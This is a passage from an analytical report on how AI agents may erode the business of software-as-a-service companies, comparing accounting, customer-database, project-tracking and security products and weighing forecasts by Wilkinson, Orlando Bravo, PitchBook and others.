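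According to PitchBook, AI start-ups argue that they can now meet such standards fairly quickly, and their sales give the claim some support. By September 2025 Harvey counted 50 of The American Lawyer's 100 top law firms as customers, and investors valued Abridge, which drafts doctors' notes, at $5.3 billion as hospitals adopted it. Certification therefore seems more likely to delay start-ups than to keep them out. Payroll software may be better protected, because an error can reach thousands of bank accounts before anyone notices, whereas a lawyer or doctor can read a draft before using it.

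Liability gives software sellers some protection because customers want someone to answer for errors, but contracts usually limit what the seller owes. Established sellers also offer fixed rules that an agent can't override, such as a limit on discounts. This advantage could shrink if agents make fewer mistakes or AI companies accept more of the risk.

So far, they prefer to keep a person involved. Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude* announces a plugin for salespeople that lets Claude update a customer's record only after the salesperson, who remains responsible for the change, approves it.

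### Four products compared

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements, and individual products will differ.

| | Accounting or payroll system | Customer database | Simple project-tracking tool | Security product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of record | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Exclusive data | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Switching costs | High | High but falling | Low | Medium |
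| Regulation and certification | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium |
| Links with other systems | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Liability | Strong | Medium | Weak | Strong |
| Revenue at risk from fewer users | Low to medium | High | High | Low to medium |

Accounting and payroll systems are the hardest to replace. Companies need a complete record for tax authorities and auditors, so an agent can't remove the need for one, as Console might with an IT ticket. Payroll sellers also often charge per employee paid rather than per user, so a customer can automate most of its payroll department without reducing its bill. The seller still loses revenue if the customer employs fewer people overall. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo names the payroll company Dayforce as one of its best-protected holdings, according to Insurance Journal's *Software Buyout King Orlando Bravo Attempts an AI-Era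 Reboot* (2026), but it bought Dayforce only this year and has an interest in presenting it favorably.

A customer database holds valuable records, but its seller charges for each sales or support employee who uses it. Wilkinson imagines one manager and five AI agents doing the work of a team of 30. At $50 a month per seat, the 29 lost seats would cost the seller $17,400 a year, even if the customer kept every record. Salesforce is already growing more slowly than its market. Vickery reports that it grew at about 9% a year for two years, while the market for customer databases and related tools has been growing at about 19%. AI support agents from companies such as Sierra took some of the growth Salesforce might have had.

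Simple project-tracking tools have the least protection. A small team can copy its open tasks into another program in an afternoon, and a missed update rarely causes legal trouble. Vickery uses Monday.com to illustrate the fear that a customer might replace a $50,000-a-year contract with a homemade version and a $20-a-month Claude subscription. Vickery considers this too simple because it overlooks security and upkeep. A large company that has connected its tracker to its other systems would agree, but a ten-person firm might not. PitchBook advises lenders to watch cancellations by small businesses, which it expects to be the first to accept "good-enough" AI replacements.

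AI agents have made an interface redundant at Notion, which makes a popular program for notes and projects. In June the company said that more than half the users of its email program, Notion Mail, handled their mail through agents, some without opening the inbox. On 22 September it closed the program's original interface to concentrate on agents. Notion chose to do this and may keep the customers, but it could no longer rely on them opening the program every day.

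Security products benefit when AI makes attacks easier. Vickery cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos exploited 72% of a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Many security companies charge by the device or by the amount of data they monitor, and agents with access to company systems give them more to monitor. PitchBook recommends that investors hold more security shares than usual.

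Share prices in June matched this ranking fairly well, though investors could be wrong about the future of any of these groups. The Next Web's *A $200bn software investor declares the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ over. Not everyone is convinced* reports that the security company CrowdStrike was up more than 50% for the year, while Monday.com was down about 45%. HubSpot, which sells customer databases, was down about 46% although its revenue was growing by more than 20%. Some lenders were less confident in security companies. Insurance Journal reports that several private credit firms declined to join a $2.5 billion refinancing of the security company Sophos, despite a steep increase in the interest offered.

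### The labs as suppliers and rivals

Software companies buy models from AI labs that also sell applications. Anthropic has said it wants to improve results for its customers, not replace them, according to The Star's *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at an event in May that software companies that confronted AI could do better than ever, while others might go bankrupt. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts SaaS Pivot as AI Coding Surges* reports that he couldn't tell whether the extra software that AI makes possible would come from existing sellers or new ones.

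Amodei was more specific in a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He thought companies would lose any protection that came from writing complicated software, while customer relationships and knowledge of a field could become more valuable. He guessed the industry would grow but have "some big losers". Anthropic needs software companies to keep buying its models, so it has an interest in telling them they can survive by using more AI.

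Anthropic competes with them more directly than that advice implies. In May it released ready-made agents for financial work. A joint venture also gave it direct access to companies owned by some of the largest private equity firms (Fortune, 2026). In June, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) warned that Anthropic's industry-specific tools threatened companies that had built their own tools on its models. Canva, which sells design software, is both a customer and a competitor of Anthropic.

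A lab could also keep its best model for itself. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, by 龙, describes reporting by The Information that labs might restrict outside access to prevent misuse, to stop rivals from training cheaper models on the answers, or to give their own applications an advantage. Anthropic deliberately weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks, but labs don't have to apply such limits in their own products. A security company that rents a model could therefore have to compete with a lab that uses a stronger version of it. Anthropic already lists a product called Claude Security.

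Harvey and the coding company Cursor have begun training their own models, which reduces this risk but costs money. Anthropic and OpenAI also have reasons for restraint. Both still earn billions of dollars from selling access to their models, and 龙 expects that Anthropic would face a large antitrust investigation if it used its position to hold back competitors.

Salesforce is working closely with Anthropic, a potential rival. On 26 August the two companies announced "Claudeforce", a partnership that began with a plugin for salespeople. Salesforce (2026) says the plugin has 37 ready-made skills, such as preparing for a meeting or reviewing expected sales. When a salesperson asks Claude to change a deal, Claude looks for a matching skill, reads its instructions and sends the request to Salesforce, which applies the customer's business rules and the salesperson's existing permissions. Claude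 also became the default model for several Salesforce products, including the assistant in Slack.

Stokes told Nuñez that Salesforce's value lies in its data and the business practices customers have built into it over many years, not in its screens. He estimated that deciding each morning which sales to work on could take "like 10,000 clicks" in Salesforce, while Claude could do it in about 30 seconds. If he is right that people will then use Salesforce's data more often, the company can earn more even if they rarely open its program.

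The pricing gives Salesforce some protection. The number of requests a customer can make through outside agents depends partly on the edition of its user licences, so a customer can't cancel its licences and keep using the plugin. But Anthropic has its own contract with the customer, who pays separately for Claude, and it handles the salesperson's daily requests. Anthropic could later recommend a cheaper database or build one, and the salesperson might barely notice the change. Salesforce can reduce that risk by offering the same access through ChatGPT and other products, which it has started to do.

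### Plenty of software, little profit

In his post of 30 November, Wilkinson accepts that the world will have more software than ever, but he expects profits to shrink because so many people will be able to make it. He compares software to aluminium, which was once expensive. When the cost of producing aluminium fell, the industry grew enormously, but craftsmen who made luxury aluminium goods lost their old business. He thinks software will come to resemble online retailing, with fierce competition and thin margins.

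One of his examples is a web-based spreadsheet that Matthew Berman, who makes videos about technology, built with Claude Fable 5.2. It took about 50 hours and would have cost roughly $11,700 at Anthropic's standard prices. The spreadsheet could calculate formulas and build pivot tables, which summarise data, but Berman hadn't checked it against every function in Excel. Wilkinson speculates that by 2031 AI might produce something like Excel in eight seconds. The work would have to get about seven times faster every year for five years, and people would still need more than eight seconds to check the result.

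In *Never Enough*, Wilkinson describes Tiny as a publicly traded company that owns profitable internet businesses. His argument could reduce their value, but Tiny also buys companies and would benefit from lower prices. Wilkinson also writes a newsletter for about 30,000 founders and investors, who find a dramatic forecast more interesting than a cautious one.

Most of his examples are products that one person can abandon without asking anyone: Chegg, the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, and Notion Mail. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, argues that whether one person can make the switch alone is crucial. A person can change spreadsheets easily, but a supply-chain system may connect several companies that would all have to agree to a change. Payroll systems are also less interchangeable than aluminium from different factories, because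 each holds years of a company's records.

Wilkinson could answer that a newcomer can reduce the old seller's profit without winning those customers. A customer's believable threat to leave may be enough to stop a price rise. Selland, an enthusiastic customer of Anthropic, likewise expects large business systems to lose business later, one workflow at a time. Wilkinson's argument would depend on prices, though, and large sellers' gross margins haven't yet fallen enough to support it.

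### A software owner says the scare is over

Orlando Bravo, the founder of Thoma Bravo, said on 10 June that the SaaSpocalypse was finished (Thoma Bravo, *Orlando Bravo on Software, IPOs and the State of Private Equity*, 2026). Aurisicchio reports that he also called software companies the gateway to "AI adoption in the enterprise". The argument is that a company will adopt AI through a supplier that already knows its business and has access to its data. Bravo said about half of the new revenue at his firm's companies came from AI and agents. Insurance Journal reports that these companies expected about $5.2 billion of AI revenue this year.

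Bravo was less sweeping in March, when he said AI would disrupt many listed software companies, according to Thoma Bravo's *Many software companies in the public markets will be disrupted by AI* (2026). A month later he told a conference that he still liked software companies that led a niche and could use AI. Semafor's *Tech dealmaker Orlando Bravo bullish on SaaS companies using AI* (2026) quotes him describing "the most incredible buying opportunities". Together, his statements mean that the panic is over and good companies will prosper, but not every software company is safe.

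His firm manages more than $180 billion, much of it in software, and needs lenders and future buyers to have confidence in the industry. It also profits from buying when others are afraid to. In February, Bloomberg's *Thoma Bravo Seeks Software Bargains in Ongoing SaaSpocalypse* (2026) reported that a managing partner, Holden Spaht, saw the sell-off as a chance to buy. Outsiders can't check the AI revenue of private companies, and the figures that listed companies report depend heavily on how they define AI revenue.

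Critics can also point to Medallia, a customer-survey company bought in 2021 in a $6.4 billion deal led by Thoma Bravo. Insurance Journal reports that Thoma Bravo lost all of the $2.5 billion it invested and that its co-investors lost about as much. Bravo replied that his firm had overestimated growth and paid too much. The details support him. Medallia's revenue grew by more than 10%, but it spent heavily to compete with Qualtrics and couldn't pay the interest on debts that rose to nearly $3 billion. Medallia is therefore weak evidence that AI destroys software companies, though it is good evidence that Bravo's firm can badly misjudge a company's growth.

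He was early but eventually right about share prices. The software sector hit another low eight days after his speech and recovered by October. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs Snowflake, disagreed with him in June and told an interviewer it was "better to be paranoid" when a competitor's improvement could erase a lead overnight.

### Software absorbs AI

Stephen Bersey, an analyst at HSBC, has argued that software will absorb AI. HSBC does business with companies and investors who have a stake in whether he is right, but its interest is less direct than Bravo's. Battelle similarly calls AI a capability that companies have to build into their work, not a finished product. A model that can draft a purchase order is useful to a manufacturer only when it has the list of approved suppliers, the budget and the names of the people who have to sign, all of which software provides.

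Battelle gives the example of IBM, which went from selling office equipment to selling time on mainframe computers. An investor who sold IBM's shares in the 1950s because computers threatened typewriters would have missed large gains. The example favors his argument, because IBM survived and many other makers of office equipment did not. Battelle does expect software companies to fail if they only defend a shrinking group of customers.

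GitLab, whose software programmers use to store, test and release code, is harder to reconcile with this view. Vickery reports that coding agents helped raise the number of software releases per user by about 35 to 45%. Yet GitLab's revenue grew at its slowest rate since the company went public. GitLab had absorbed AI in the sense that customers used its product more, but it charged per user, so it earned little from the extra use.

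Someone who shares Bersey's view could reply that GitLab can keep its business and needs to change only its prices. Its existing customers were still paying 18% more than a year earlier. The reply is fair as long as customers accept the new prices, but they might instead find that a cheaper program can handle releases once agents do most of the work.

### Selling the finished work

PitchBook's analysts agree with Wilkinson that companies will stop buying SaaS, but they call the SaaSpocalypse a "false prophecy". They favour "service as software", their name for selling completed work that is paid for from the customer's wage budget as well as its software budget.

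The analysts expect this to benefit both established companies, which would keep the most important systems of record, and newcomers, which would win customer support and work that crosses several programs. They tell investors to avoid companies that depend on selling seats and whose customers can easily switch. The simple project tracker fits that description. PitchBook sells data and research to investors, who clearly want forecasts of large new markets, but its advice is more useful because it also names likely losers.

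PitchBook says that coding is becoming free and that AI models are interchangeable. If so, competition should push the $10,000 a year it expects per workflow towards the cost of inference. PitchBook argues that few companies have the data, business rules and trust to do the work safely. That is plausible for payroll but much less so for simple customer questions, a market that newcomers have already entered.

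A company that sells finished work may also have to take more responsibility for errors, because it can't blame the person using the software, as a seller of tools often can. If one customer in 20 has an error each year that costs the seller $50,000 to fix, the average annual cost is $2,500 per customer, a quarter of the $10,000 price.

### Facts, timing and winners

Wilkinson thinks agents can move a company's data so easily that companies will no longer be locked in to old systems, while PitchBook thinks replacing a core system will remain difficult. Companies could settle much of this factual disagreement by publishing what such moves cost, how long they took and how many failed. PitchBook also expects sellers to keep a good share of what automation saves, while Wilkinson expects competition to force them to pass nearly all of it on to customers through lower prices.

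Their disagreement with Bravo is partly about timing. Bravo was talking in June about a panic that had begun four months earlier, while Wilkinson's speculation extends to 2031. Selland thinks this year's recovery in share prices only reflects how slowly customers leave. PitchBook estimated in February that the market was forcing software companies to change about 18 months before the technology would be ready for full use.

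Vickery argues that seats will disappear more slowly than investors feared, citing a Danish study that found no effect on working hours or hiring two years after ChatGPT's release. That period ended before agents could do long stretches of office work, so the study is better evidence about the effects of chatbots than about those of the agents companies are buying now. Some researchers also expect productivity to rise sharply after a delay while companies reorganise.

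The sources largely agree that the software industry will grow. Wilkinson expects far more software, Amodei expects a larger industry, and Bravo, Bersey and PitchBook all expect established companies to share in the growth. Amodei suggested that if the possibilities of AI grew tenfold, existing software companies might grow by half and still end up with a smaller share of the total. The owner of a payroll company would probably be content with that, but the owner of a simple project tracker can't count on growing as much as the average company.
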